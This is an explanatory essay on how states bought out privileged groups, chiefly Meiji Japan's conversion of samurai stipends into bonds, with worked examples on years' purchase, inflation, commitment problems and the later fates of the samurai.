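# Buying out displaced elites: what happened when samurai, landlords and slaveowners had their claims turned into money and bonds

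## What does it mean to buy out a privileged group?

A government buys out a privileged group when it ends an income the group receives by law or custom and pays the group for the loss. The income may be a stipend for hereditary soldiers, the rent of an estate, or the proceeds of owning other people. The payment may be in cash, government bonds or shares. Japan bought out its samurai in the 1870s. When Britain ended slavery in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape, it paid slaveowners £20 million, according to History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave Ownership*. Later British governments financed the sale of Irish estates to the tenants who farmed them, and land reforms from Russia to Zimbabwe offered landlords compensation on very different terms. Economists of AI have begun to study these episodes because people who lose their work to machines may face a similar exchange.

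A privileged group that is bought out exchanges a political claim, meaning an income that lasts only while the state honours it, for a financial asset that the owner can sell, leave to children or convert into another investment. The two overlap. Landlords and slaveowners could already sell and bequeath what they owned, though the law that upheld their ownership was insecure, and a government bond is itself a promise by the state. But a bondholder who starts to doubt that promise can sell the bond, whereas a samurai could not sell his place on a lord's payroll.

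Over a century, English tithes were converted from a claim on farm produce into a financial asset. A tithe was a tenth of a farm's produce, owed each year to the local church and clergy. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Tithes* explains that after the Reformation much church land passed to private owners, who inherited the right to tithes along with it. Most parishes still paid in kind until 1836, when Parliament turned the tithe into a yearly sum of money, the tithe rentcharge. The *Tithe Act 1936* abolished the rentcharge on 2 October 1936. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Tithe Commissioners and Successors*, the tithe owners received government stock paying 3%, and the landowners paid the state an annuity for sixty years to fund it. (Irish tenants paid for their farms through the state in much the same way.) The tithe owners now held a security instead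 of a claim on any farmer or field.

Commutation means ending a recurring entitlement by exchanging it for a fixed sum or a financial asset. The 1836 Act had "commutation" in its title, but commutation in this stricter sense came in 1936.

### Pricing an income

The price of an income is traditionally stated in years' purchase, the number of years of income that would add up to the price. An estate that brings in £1,000 a year and sells for £20,000 has sold for 20 years' purchase. Dividing the income by the price gives the buyer's yearly return, here 5%. *Was Capital Expensive in the Colonial Countryside* (Nagar, 2026) uses rents and land prices in northern India in this way to measure what land earned for its owner. It finds that by 1870 the rates used to price land there were usually below 5%, meaning that land sold for more than 20 years' rent.

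Whether a given number of years' purchase is generous depends on what the seller can earn on the money. In the eighteenth century, land commonly sold for about thirty years' purchase in England and twenty in France, where interest rates were higher. A French seller who lent out the proceeds at French rates did not necessarily end up with less to live on.

When the payment is a bond, the starting point for that return is the coupon, the yearly interest as a percentage of the bond's face value. The share of the old income that survives the exchange is then

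income retained = years' purchase × yearly return.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a stipend of £100 a year. Anna gets bonds with a face value of £1,400, or 14 years' purchase, and a 7% coupon. They pay £98 a year, so she keeps 98% of her income. Ben gets £500 of bonds, or 5 years' purchase, at 5%. They pay £25 a year, so he keeps 25%. A government can set both kinds of terms in one reform, and Japan graded its bonds by rank in 1876.

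The formula applies to someone who holds the bonds and spends only the interest, which Ben may not be able to do. If he goes on spending £100 a year and sells bonds at face value to cover the gap, his capital will last just under six years. Anna's would last nearly 58 years if she did the same. Ben's position gets worse if many people like him sell at once, because the market price can fall well below face value. At 80% of face value, his £500 of bonds would fetch £400.

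Anna's income is also at risk, but over a longer period. Most bonds have a date on which the government repays the principal. If it repays her £1,400 when interest rates are 5%, reinvesting the money will earn her £70 a year instead of £98, even though nobody has broken a promise to her.

### What inflation does to a fixed payment

All these sums are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for changes in prices. Their real value is what they can buy. With inflation of 3% a year, prices after 20 years are about 1.81 times their starting level (1.03²⁰), so a fixed payment buys about 55% of what it bought at the start (1 ÷ 1.81). Anna's £98 then buys what about £54 bought at the start, and Ben's £25 buys what about £14 did. The real value of the principal falls by the same proportion. At 6% inflation, less than a third of the real value would be left after 20 years.

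Anna could protect herself by saving. At 3% inflation, she has to add 3% to her capital every year to maintain its real value. In the first year that takes £42 of her £98, leaving £56 to spend. For anyone who wants the income to last, the formula should therefore use the real return, which is the coupon minus inflation. This gives 14 × 4% = 56% for Anna and 5 × 2% = 10% for Ben.

Exchanging an old income for bonds can expose the recipient to a new risk from inflation, depending on how the old income responded to prices. A tithe paid in grain is worth more money when the price of grain rises, and a landlord can try to raise the rent, but a 3% stock pays the same number of pounds every year until it expires. This risk does not appear in the terms on the day of the exchange. If prices fall, the fixed payment buys more each year.

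### Why pay people the state could expropriate?

A government strong enough to end a group's income by decree may still pay the group, partly because it fears how the group would respond. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, describes this as the standing dilemma of authoritarian reformers, who have the force to abolish a costly privilege but may face losers with the influence and skill to fight back. Buying them off with a continuing income keeps the peace but uses up the revenue that the reform was meant to free.

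Japan's new rulers built up a central army before they abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and they also paid pensions. Even so, four major revolts broke out within a year of the end of samurai stipends in 1876, and more than 30,000 former samurai joined the largest. The great majority stayed at home, however. Yamada attributes this less to the bonds, whose interest was too small for most households to live on, than to the government's care in finding positions for the men who could have led a revolt. If he is right, a government that pays to avert resistance has no reason to compensate everyone in full, as long as it pays or employs enough of the people who pose a threat.

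A state that plans to borrow again may also compensate the people whose property it seizes so that lenders will still trust it. The closest systematic evidence concerns foreign companies rather than domestic elites. In *The Politics of Compensation for Expropriation*, Pereyra-Johnston (2013) notes that many governments that break contracts with foreign investors later pay them at least some compensation, and argues that they do so to manage the negative consequences of the seizure. It is uncertain how far this applies to a local aristocracy, since foreign investors can move their money to other countries. It applies best where the state pays in bonds and expects the public to keep buying them.

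The group may also sit in the legislature that has to pass the law, and British slaveowners are the clearest case. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, points out that Parliament's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 had left slavery itself in place. When the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed in May 1823 to end slavery gradually, he faced a lobby, the West India Interest, which had the support of many members of Parliament and influence with ministers, according to a briefing by SOAS (2023), a college of the University of London. Buxton told the Commons that the planters had no moral right to enslave anyone. The planters answered that they had bought in good faith into a trade that the law permitted. By the middle of the 1820s, as History Workshop notes, their own society was resigned to losing slavery. The remaining dispute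 was over the terms, which a group with votes in Parliament was well placed to influence. The good-faith argument also supported the planters' claim for money better than it supported slavery itself.

### The promise that nobody can enforce

The two sides may fail to agree on a buy-out even when both would gain from it. Land reform, for instance, often raises farm output, so the new owners could in principle compensate the old ones and still come out ahead. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 paper "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" argues that this does not hold for political power, because contracts need an enforcer and no court can enforce them against whoever controls the state.

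The commitment problem affects both sides. Rulers who keep their power can promise reform and then go back on it. If they instead give up power in return for payment, their successors no longer have any incentive to pay them, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024). The document explains the prize given to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, and it illustrates the problem with a small model that uses invented numbers.

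Imagine 100 people with equal assets, 10 of whom rule. Each asset earns £10 a year in the open economy, where the rulers can tax away all of that income. It earns only £6 if hidden in the informal economy, but the rulers can take only half. The 90 subjects therefore hide their assets and keep £3 each, or £270 in all. The rulers collect another £270 from them and earn £100 on their own assets, for a total of £370. Everyone's income adds up to £640. It would be £1,000 if the subjects felt safe enough to work in the open.

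There is £360 to gain, and a buy-out could share it equally. The rulers would give up the power to tax in return for £450 a year, which would leave them with £550 and the subjects with £450, each £180 better off. But once the rulers have given up the power, the subjects hold £900 and nobody can make them hand over half of it. The rulers foresee being left with only their own £100, so they keep the power to tax, and neither side gets the extra £180.

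The model's other result is worse for elites. If enough assets would survive a revolt (more than 30% of the total, with these numbers), the rulers give way to avoid one and get nothing in return.

This result is too stark to describe history. The model runs for a single round and treats each group as one person, and displaced elites have quite often received something. Still, the mechanism seems sound. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even where using them meant handing power to the other side. Landowners who resist reform often reason like the rulers in the example. They doubt that they will ever receive the full value of their land, let alone of the local influence that went with it.

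Replacing a stipend with a bond gives the old elite some protection against repudiation. Only the recipients of a stipend have reason to defend it, but recipients of bonds can sell them to banks and savers. Once they have sold some, a government that defaults hurts people whose goodwill it still needs and raises the cost of its next loan. Bonds don't protect against inflation, though. If a government pays every coupon on time for 20 years while inflation runs at 3%, the last payment is worth 45% less in real terms than the government promised.

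### Better off in what, and compared with what?

"Welfare" can mean several things here, and one can rise while another falls. The formula measures income. Capital is what the family could sell or borrow against, and Ben, who lost three quarters of his income, may for a few years have more ready money than he ever had before. Office and standing are separate from both. When Japan abolished the domains, it took away their lords' power to rule but let them keep their private assets and made them members of a new peerage, the kazoku. A table of incomes would show neither the lost power nor the new rank. The children's position depends on things the settlement does not fix, such as how many heirs share the bonds, or whether a parent spent the principal on schooling or lost it in a bad investment.

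Comparing a family's income before and after the buy-out shows the effect of the buy-out only if the old income would otherwise have continued unchanged, and many of these incomes were already falling. Before 1871 more than three quarters of Japan's domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three times that much, according to figures Yamada takes from the historian Hiroki Ochiai. The new government had expected the lords to resist, but they all accepted peacefully, many of them apparently glad to be rid of the debts.

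How much the buy-out cost Anna depends on what would have happened without it. After 20 years of 3% inflation, her bonds give her the purchasing power of £54, so her income has fallen by nearly half in real terms. If her old stipend would have lost 3% of its real value every year anyway, it too would have been worth £54, and the buy-out cost her almost nothing. If her stipend would otherwise have been confiscated, she gained the whole £54.

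The right comparison is with the counterfactual, which is what the group would have had without the buy-out. Nobody observed that, so historians have to reconstruct it from debts, rents that were already falling, or the fate of similar people who got different terms. For slaveowners in the 1820s, the counterfactual was probably abolition a few years later, on terms that might have been better or worse for them, rather than permanent slavery.

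## How were samurai stipends turned into bonds, and who lost most?

Most of Japan's samurai had already lost part of their stipends by the time they received bonds in exchange for them. The 1876 terms left the poorest recipients with 98% of a year's stipend, but for many families that stipend was already a fraction of what the previous generation had received. Who lost most therefore depends on the date from which losses are measured.

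### An income in rice

A samurai's stipend, or karoku, was a hereditary yearly payment from his lord in return for military service. It was measured in koku, each about 180 litres of rice. Until 1868, the shogun, the country's military ruler, and between 250 and 300 domain lords paid these stipends. Former samurai made up about 5% of the population, according to Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond*, and stipends took between a quarter and a third of all government spending in the early 1870s. The share had been higher in the domains. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* estimates that stipends took more than half of a domain's spending, or about 70% if the lord's own income is included.

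The government removed the military reason for these payments in January 1873, when it introduced conscription. In *日本の内戦後平和構築における経済的側面*, a study of how Japan dismantled samurai privilege, Fuchinoue (淵ノ上) points out that the samurai had received their stipends as the only class that owed military service. They were still the only class receiving stipends, even though every class now owed service.

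### Cuts without compensation

The new government first cut the stipends of the shogun's own retainers, whose side had lost the civil war of 1868–69. Nakamura calculates that their stipends had fallen by about 82% by January 1870. Among those who had followed the shogun's family to its new domain at Shizuoka, the men with the largest fiefs lost more than 98% of their income, while the lowest ranks lost nothing. The average stipend at Shizuoka was 10.9 koku, which Nakamura thinks was barely enough to keep a family alive.

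Elsewhere the domains made the cuts. In 1869, when the lords formally returned their territories to the emperor, the government set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue and told the domains to reduce their retainers' stipends. Many domains cut their highest-ranking samurai to a tenth of their old stipends, cut the middle ranks by less and left the lowest ranks' stipends largely unchanged. Many lords' incomes rose, however, because their households had been living on less than a tenth of the domain's revenue. By 1871 stipends across the country had fallen by 38% measured in rice, or by 44% excluding the lords.

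Five domains also turned the reduced stipends into certificates that samurai could buy and sell, and three of the five started buying the certificates back. The central government later used this as its model.

After the government abolished the domains in August 1871, the national treasury had to pay every stipend (National Archives of Japan, *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*). Early in 1872 the Ministry of Finance proposed to cut ordinary samurai stipends by a third on average and exchange the rest for certificates worth six times the reduced annual stipend, paying 10% interest. Samurai would have kept 40% of their income (two thirds × 6 × 10%). Yoshida Kiyonari, the official who went abroad to borrow the money, considered this generous because he believed the state owed the samurai nothing. Senior ministers travelling in the United States thought the plan too drastic,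 and the government suspended it. Yoshida still raised a smaller loan in London in January 1873, which *On the Seven Per Cent Sterling Foreign Loan floated in 1873* (Senda, 1984) traces to this plan.

### The voluntary offer

On 27 December 1873 the government announced a tax on stipends and offered to buy out anyone with a stipend below 100 koku who wanted to take up farming or trade. The tax rose with the size of the stipend, from 0.2% to 35%, and took about a tenth of the total. Ikeda (池田) sets out the terms of the offer in *秩禄処分の経過と公債交付*, a study of the bonds that the government issued to end the stipends. A samurai who gave up a hereditary stipend received six years' worth of it, and one who gave up a stipend for life received four, at the local rice price of 1873. Half came in cash and half in bonds paying 8% interest. He could use the bonds to buy state forest and uncultivated land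 at about half the market price. The government extended the offer to larger stipends on 5 November 1874 and withdrew it on 14 July 1875.

A samurai who exchanged his stipend for a sum worth six years of it, half in cash and half in 8% bonds, received bond interest equal to 24% of his old annual stipend. He kept 48% of his old income only if he also earned 8% a year on the cash.

About a third of all recipients accepted. They received 35.9 million yen, of which 19.3 million was cash, partly from the London loan. Ikeda divides the total among 138,500 people to get an average payment of 264 yen, which is probably too low. In *The Samurai Disestablished*, Sakeda and Akita count 94,656 people, which makes the average about 379 yen. They explain that an official total similar to Ikeda's counts requests rather than people, because a samurai could apply for the cash and the bonds separately. According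 to Nakamura, the government ended the scheme because many who accepted were so poor that they spent the money on living costs.

### Abei Iwane's petition

Abei Iwane, a samurai from the north-eastern domain of Nihonmatsu, spent a year fighting for the right to accept the buyout. Nihonmatsu had fought on the losing side in 1868. Abei's father killed himself when the castle fell, and Abei spent about three months in prison. His father's stipend had been 65 koku, and Abei's was 16. In 1874 he was farming and raising silkworms, and he petitioned to hand his stipend back.

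The governor of Fukushima prefecture, Yasuba Yasukazu, didn't want Abei to exchange his stipend for a payout. Yasuba thought that most samurai were unprepared to earn a living, and his officials decided to approve only petitioners who had experience of a trade or were already succeeding in one. In December 1874 a local official called the petitioners together and warned them that they would forfeit that year's stipend and receive a sum based on the previous year's lower rice price. When he returned the petitions in January, everyone took theirs back except Abei, whose petition the prefecture said it had lost.

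Abei replied on 7 March 1875 with a long and rather rude position paper. He told the governor that compassion had no place in administration, that nobody could predict which samurai would succeed, and that the offer existed to give capital to people who had none. But he objected mainly to the stipend itself, writing that anyone who took an unearned income for a day robbed someone else in the country of a day's labour. Yasuba accepted the petition five days later.

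Under the rule Sakeda and Akita describe, Abei should have received about 166 yen in cash and 166 yen in bonds, not the 27.06 yen of each that they report. Rice in Nihonmatsu averaged 3.45 yen a koku in 1872–74, so his stipend of 16 koku was worth about 55 yen a year, or 331 yen over six years. Their figure is close to half of a single year's stipend.

The corrected sum shows how much Abei lost by acting on his principles. If he had kept his stipend until the compulsory exchange of 1876, he would have received about 662 yen in 7% bonds, paying 46 yen a year. The bonds he got in 1875 paid 13 yen a year, so his 166 yen in cash had to earn 20% a year to make up the difference. That was a high return to expect from two plots of mulberry trees. The governor's advice to wait was financially sound, but neither man could have known it, since the previous plan, in 1872, had been harsher than the offer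 Abei accepted.

Abei was unusual even among the few who wanted the exchange. Sakeda and Akita estimate that 10% to 20% of the local samurai were willing to give up their stipends, and all the others who had petitioned took the official's advice in January. But his case shows that resistance to reform could come from a protective official as well as from the people losing the privilege.

### Compulsion

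Before abolishing the remaining stipends, the government removed their protection against inflation. In September 1875 it converted each stipend from rice to a fixed sum in yen, using the average local rice price of 1872–74. As Ikeda notes, rice prices were rising and continued to rise, so the change held down the state's costs at the recipients' expense. The government later based the bonds on these fixed sums.

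The decree of 5 August 1876 ended all remaining stipends, starting in 1877, whether or not the holders agreed. The terms had been in dispute for almost a year. Kido Takayoshi, one of the government's leading figures, objected that the Ministry of Finance's draft was too hard on the lords and on middle- and upper-ranking samurai. The final version was slightly better for holders of stipends of 60,000 yen or more and slightly worse for low-ranking samurai.

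Basco and Tang reproduce the full schedule, which has 30 bands. The table groups these bands by coupon and adds Nakamura's figures for the number of holders and the average bond.

| Yearly stipend | Years' purchase | Coupon | Income retained | Holders | Average bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen and over | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25% to 37.5% | 519 | 60,527 yen |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46.5% to 66% | 15,377 | 1,628 yen |
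| Under 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 80.5% to 98% | 262,317 | 415 yen |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 10 | 10% | 100% | 35,304 | 265 yen |

Both parts of the formula favoured small stipends. A lord with 70,000 yen a year got Ben's terms from the earlier example and kept 25% of his income, while a samurai with 20 yen a year got Anna's and kept 98%. If the government had paid everyone a 5% coupon, the samurai would have kept 70%.

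These percentages apply to hereditary stipends. Someone with a stipend for life received bonds worth half as many years of income, so a life stipend of 20 yen became bonds that paid yearly interest equal to 49% of the stipend. His heirs could inherit the bonds, which partly made up for the cut, since the stipend would have ended at his death. Holders of stipends for a fixed number of years received still less.

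Nakamura gives a higher figure for the top group, 34% to 44%, because he compares the bond interest with the stipend after the 1873 tax. His figure is better if the tax would have become permanent, in which case the exchange itself cost the richest less. Abei had pointed out to his governor that the government's own ordinance called the tax temporary. If it was, the lowest figure for the richest is 25%.

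About 92% of the stipends exchanged for 10% bonds belonged to samurai from Kagoshima. Many of the new government's leaders came from there, and the largest samurai revolt began there six months after the decree. Fuchinoue suggests that the government gave Kagoshima special terms because its samurai were unhappy with the exchange, or to make up for other grievances.

### Keeping most of very little

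The small holders kept almost all of their income, but it was too little to live on. The average holder of 7% bonds had 415 yen in bonds, which paid 29 yen a year. That was 8 sen a day (there are 100 sen in a yen), a third of the 24 sen an unskilled labourer earned for a day's work. Nakamura puts a poor family's living costs at 100 to 120 yen a year, so the interest covered between a quarter and 30% of them. Even the best-off small holders, who received 77 yen a year in interest, could not support a family on it.

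The result is much the same when measured in rice. At the average Tokyo price of six yen a koku for 1872–74, 29 yen bought just under five koku. The shogun's former retainers at Shizuoka had been struggling on more than twice that amount.

The bonds did not cause most of this poverty. A holding of 415 yen, at 12.5 to 14 times the annual stipend, implies a stipend of only 30 to 33 yen a year, so the typical recipient had already needed another source of income before 1876. But the payment could now run out, because a household that could sell its bonds could spend the 415 yen.

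Holders of 6% bonds, the next group up, received about 98 yen a year in interest on average, roughly what a poor family needed. The 519 people with 5% bonds received about 3,026 yen on average, more than a hundred times as much as the average small holder. They were 0.2% of the recipients but received 18% of the bonds by value. At the top, 67 former lords held more than 100,000 yen each and, according to Nakamura, remained among the richest people in Japan throughout the Meiji era (1868–1912).

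The government also finished repaying small holders first. It paid off the 7% bonds in 1891 and the 6% bonds in 1893, but the 5% bonds not until 1906. A samurai who prudently kept his bonds therefore received his 98% for about 14 years at most, and then, like Anna, had to reinvest the principal.

### What the state paid and what it saved

The 1876 bonds came to about 174 million yen. With the 36 million from the voluntary exchange, the government paid 210 million yen to end the stipends. Basco and Tang put this total at nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876. It was less than three years' government revenue, judging by the Japanese Ministry of Finance's pre-war statistics (*戦前期主要統計*), which record central revenue of 85.5 million yen for the accounting period covering 1873 and 73.4 million for the next. Basco and Tang's description of it as six times revenue therefore looks too high.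 The debt was still enormous to take on at once, which explains why the government paid in bonds that it could redeem over three decades.

The bonds cut the government's yearly costs by a third. If rice is valued at 1872–74 prices throughout, stipends cost 34.6 million yen in 1869 and 22.7 million in 1871, when the domains disappeared. By 1876 the tax and the voluntary exchange had reduced the cost to 17.6 million. Interest on the new bonds was 11.5 million in 1877, and unlike the stipends it would eventually stop.

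### Who lost most?

The same figures show that about 60% of the income the samurai and their lords lost had gone by 1871, before the government had paid compensation on a national scale. Nakamura adds 8% interest on the earlier cash and bonds to the interest on the 1876 bonds and gets 14.5 million yen for 1879, about 42% of the stipends ten years before. The recipients had thus lost some 20 million yen a year, about 12 million of it by 1871 through cuts for which they received nothing.

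This helps explain why historians disagree about how generous the settlement was. Ikeda calls the compensation fairly generous and thinks it reflected a wish to keep the old ruling class at the head of the new society. Nakamura thinks the settlement came close to abolition without payment. His *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)* (1985) contrasts it with France, where a 1790 law let peasants buy out their lords' dues for 20 to 25 times the yearly amount. But the French cancelled those dues without compensation three years later, so any lord whose peasants had not yet paid did worse than a samurai. Still, French lords generally kept the land they had managed themselves, while Japanese lords and samurai kept almost no land.

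Nakamura is more convincing on the whole period from 1868, and Ikeda on the terms that holders of small stipends got in 1876, but neither conclusion applies to every rank of samurai.

In 1876 the lords kept the smallest share of their income, but the 1869 rule had often raised that income. The new government also took over or cancelled their domains' debts, but not their retainers' private debts.

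Upper retainers probably lost the most in proportion to what they had before 1868, because their stipends were cut first by their domains and again in the conversion to bonds. A man with a stipend of 1,000 koku, in a domain that reduced its senior samurai to a tenth, was left with 100 koku, worth 600 yen at Tokyo prices. In 1876 he received bonds worth 8.5 years of that reduced income, which at 6% interest paid 306 yen a year. His original stipend would have been worth 6,000 yen at the same rice price, so he kept about 5% of his former income. He could still feed his family on the interest, but a low-ranking samurai who had lost only a tenth of his income could not.

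## What became of the samurai after the exchange?

After 1876 a samurai family's fortunes depended less on its terms in the schedule than on whether it could afford to keep its bonds until they were repaid. The government had thirty years to repay them, and Basco and Tang record that it had redeemed them all by 1906. A family that waited got its principal back. But the average small holder received 29 yen a year in interest and had living costs of 100 yen or more, so few such households could wait long.

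### The cost of selling early

According to Yamada, the government feared that a rush to sell the bonds for gold would lower their price and unsettle the samurai it had just pensioned off, so it tried to steer the bonds into new banks.

The 1877 war against the Satsuma rebels of Kagoshima made it harder for samurai to wait for their bonds to be repaid. The government printed money to pay for the war, and the new banks issued notes too. By 1880 rice in Tokyo cost more than ten yen a koku, up from an average of six in 1872–74. The average small bondholder's interest, which had bought nearly five koku, now bought less than three.

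Inflation also hurt anyone who had to sell their bonds. When savers expect prices to rise, they want higher interest, so a bond with a fixed coupon sells for less. Assuming, for illustration, that a buyer could earn 10% elsewhere, he would pay about 72 yen for a 100-yen bond with a 7% coupon and thirty years to run. At that price, the average small holder's 415 yen of bonds would have fetched 298 yen, enough for 28 koku of rice at 1880 prices. The face value would have bought 69 koku at 1872–74 prices. Basco and Tang think that inflation made some samurai doubt the government's promise and sell at a discount. Yamada adds that others lost their bonds in speculation because they did not yet understand how markets worked.

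Matsukata Masayoshi became finance minister in 1881, cut spending and withdrew paper money. By 1884 the price of rice had fallen to about half its peak, and 29 yen again bought more than five koku. Families who had kept their bonds through the inflation recovered their purchasing power, but for those who had sold in 1880 the loss was permanent. Samurai who had borrowed to start a business were also worse off, because they had to repay the same number of yen from lower revenue.

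The schedule had favoured small holders, but they were also the most at risk of having to sell their bonds. A former lord's 5% bonds would have sold for even less, about 53 yen per 100 at the 10% market interest rate in my example, but he didn't need to sell them.

### Banks built from bonds

Japan's first national banking law, passed in 1872, produced only a handful of banks. They did poorly, partly because they had to redeem their notes in gold, according to Yamamura (1967) in *The Role of the Samurai in the Development of Modern Banking*. The revised law of 1876 dropped that requirement and let founders put up 80% of a bank's capital in government bonds.

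This offer was attractive to samurai who had bonds but little cash. A group with 80,000 yen in bonds and 20,000 yen in currency could open a bank with a capital of 100,000 yen, deposit the bonds with the government and issue 80,000 yen in notes against them. The bonds still paid interest while the bank lent out the notes. If the bonds paid 7% and the loans, say, 10%, the bank would earn 5,600 yen a year from the bonds and 8,000 yen from the loans, before costs and bad debts.

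The number of national banks rose from 6 in 1876 to 153 three years later. Samurai and peers supplied 76% of the banks' capital in 1879, merchants 14.6% and farmers 3.5%. Most samurai, however, did not become bankers. Basco and Tang report that only 27% of the bonds by value went into national banks, and even that may be too high. Twenty-seven percent of the 1876 issue would be 47 million yen, but the banks' entire capital was about 39 million. The percentage can be right only if the banks took bonds at well below face value, or if it refers to a smaller total.

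The shareholders were also a small minority. Jha's *Swords into Bank Shares* (2012) counts 29,360 former samurai and nobles who held 30.6 million yen of bank stock in 1878, alongside 4,730 commoners who held 8.9 million. About 313,000 people received bonds under the 1876 decree, so fewer than one in ten of them can have owned bank shares.

Much of the 30.6 million yen belonged to a few hundred peers. In 1877 the former lords pooled their bonds in the Fifteenth National Bank, with Mōri Motonori, whose father had been lord of Chōshū, as president. Yamamura puts the average capital of the other 152 banks at about 130,000 yen, or just under 20 million yen altogether, which leaves the peers' bank with close to half of all national bank capital. By this estimate, ordinary shizoku, the legal class that contained most former samurai, held perhaps 11 or 12 million yen, or about 400 yen per shareholder.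 That was roughly the full value of an average small holder's bond, all invested in a single local bank.

The former lords, now peers, had better prospects. Japanese merchants were reluctant to finance railways and other unfamiliar industries, and the government did not want foreigners to own them. The lords financed them instead, and Yamada argues that this encouraged commoners to invest as well. Some lords hired their former retainers to run the businesses they financed. Their bank also lent the government money to help pay for its war against rebel samurai in 1877.

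It is harder to say who ran the ordinary banks. Yamamura studied the histories of 62 of them to challenge the view that samurai had led the way in modern banking. In his sample, banks dominated by commoners had an average capital of 180,000 yen and those dominated by samurai had 158,000 yen, though he warns that the sample is too small and varied to show that commoners' banks were larger in general. Classifying the banks took some judgement. Merchants put up slightly more than samurai to found the Seventeenth National Bank, 55,800 yen against 49,200, but a former chief minister of the local domain organised it and most of its officers were samurai. Yamamura counted it as mainly a samurai bank, while another historian, Asakura, had classed it as merchant-run.

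The banks may also have mattered less to industry than one would expect from their number. Miwa and Ramseyer (2024) use the silk trade to argue that demand from industry attracted finance, much of it informal credit from merchants, and that government leadership mattered little.

Basco and Tang find that the bonds changed regional economies. Between 1874 and 1890, in prefectures with railways, each extra 1% of bonds per head was associated with income growth nearly 12% higher in services and 27% lower in farming. The effects were smaller over the period to 1940, and the average prefecture grew no faster overall. These results are little guide to how the samurai themselves fared, because the study measures where bondholders lived in 1876. A samurai could have sold his bond cheaply to a local merchant, who then used it as bank capital in the same town.

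### Land, loans and failed shops

The government also tried to turn samurai into farmers and businessmen under a policy called shizoku jusan ("giving former samurai productive work"). It offered them land, loans and places in state projects until 1890.

Farming was the obvious new occupation for samurai, who had lived on the land before the seventeenth century, but farmers already owned nearly all the good fields, so the samurai got what was left. *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period* (Harootunian 1960) describes a scheme that enlisted 144 former samurai to reclaim Kojima Bay in Okayama prefecture. By 1876 none of them was making a satisfactory living from his plot. A larger project at Lake Inawashiro in Fukushima, begun in 1879, was expected to open up about 9,800 acres. Settlers there could get money for expenses, tools and up to seven acres a family. At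 seven acres each, the project had room for 1,400 families, out of about 400,000 samurai households in Japan.

The government settled samurai on the northern island of Hokkaido as soldier-farmers to guard against Russia. It recruited them from the impoverished north-east, where many domains had fought for the shogun. Elsewhere it set up silk mills, which employed many samurai daughters.

Many samurai went into business without waiting for a scheme. A contemporary chronicle that Harootunian quotes lists curio shops, restaurants, sake shops, tea rooms and fish markets, many of which soon closed because their owners had no experience or had chosen careless partners. Some ventures succeeded. In Ibaraki prefecture, 433 samurai pooled their money to start a mulberry company, and in 1874 a newspaper held them up as a model for the country.

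Yamada cites a survey of 342 state-supported ventures, in which 46% had good financial results, 35% mixed and 19% bad. That is a respectable record for beginners doing business during Matsukata's deflation. Silk ventures did better than most because foreign demand was growing. In Fukuoka, upper-ranking samurai generally did better than lower-ranking ones because they had more capital and more administrative experience.

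The survey covers ventures, however, and most families never had a share in one. Officials in Okayama reported in 1883 that most of the local samurai were unemployed or doing menial work such as pulling rickshaws. The officials were asking for help, so they may have exaggerated. Harootunian is rightly wary of such evidence, because contemporaries counted pulling a rickshaw as a sign of ruin even though it was a job. Some writers have claimed that former samurai made up a third of the labour force, about 100,000 people, but he thinks the data are too poor to tell.

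A loan could serve the government's purpose even if the venture it funded failed. The historian Seiichi Andō, whom Yamada follows here, argues that the loans gave the government time and made the transition easier for samurai. They also cost much less than stipends, and the government could stop lending once the danger of revolt had passed.

### Did the exchange cause the revolts?

The exchange of samurai stipends for bonds may have helped provoke revolts, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The government made the exchange compulsory in August 1876, three revolts broke out that autumn, and the Satsuma Rebellion began the following February. However, the government also banned samurai from wearing swords in 1876, and samurai in Saga had rebelled in 1874, when the exchange was still voluntary.

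The terms of the exchange do not match the pattern of revolt either. Samurai from Kagoshima received nearly all the 10% bonds, the best in the schedule, and they led by far the largest rising. The shogun's former retainers at Shizuoka had suffered some of the deepest cuts in the country but did not revolt. If poor compensation had been the main cause, the larger rising should have been at Shizuoka. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Kagoshima's samurai had won the civil war, still had their weapons and had a famous leader in Saigō Takamori, who had resigned from the government in 1873. The men at Shizuoka had lost the war and had little left to fight with.

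The government paid the first interest on the bonds in November 1877, about two months after the Satsuma Rebellion ended, so the rebels fought the whole war after losing their stipends and before receiving any money in return. Earlier payment might have kept some of them at home, but it would have done little for those who objected to losing their swords and rank.

Even if each of the 30,000 or so Satsuma rebels came from a different household, they represented under 8% of samurai families. The decree gave everyone with a stipend a grievance, but turning that grievance into a war required arms, leaders and local organisation, and few places had all three.

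### A stake in peace

Saumitra Jha, an economist at Stanford, offers a more hopeful account in which bank shares turned potential rebels into investors. He explains in an interview with Singh (2026), *Saumitra Jha On Using Finance To Build Social Cohesion*, that samurai supplied the bonds for a bank and commoners supplied the currency. The former warriors therefore shared in the profits of silk and cotton merchants and would lose money if fighting disrupted local trade. The lords, who had the most to gain from breaking away, put their wealth into railways that depended on a united country.

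In Jha's 2012 model, people support a political change if their assets would earn more under it, so an asset alters its owner's politics only if its return depends on which side wins.

Jha tested this on seventeenth-century England. Using data on 548 members of the Long Parliament, which fought Charles I, he compared those who owned shares in overseas trading companies with those who did not. Among members who were not merchants, shareholders were about 25 percentage points more likely to support Parliament. Since people who buy shares may differ in other ways, he also used differences in when members came of age. News of Francis Drake's raids on Spanish shipping set off a craze for overseas ventures in 1585, and men who came of age soon afterwards were especially likely to invest. Estimates based on this timing vary a good deal, though several also link shares to support for Parliament.

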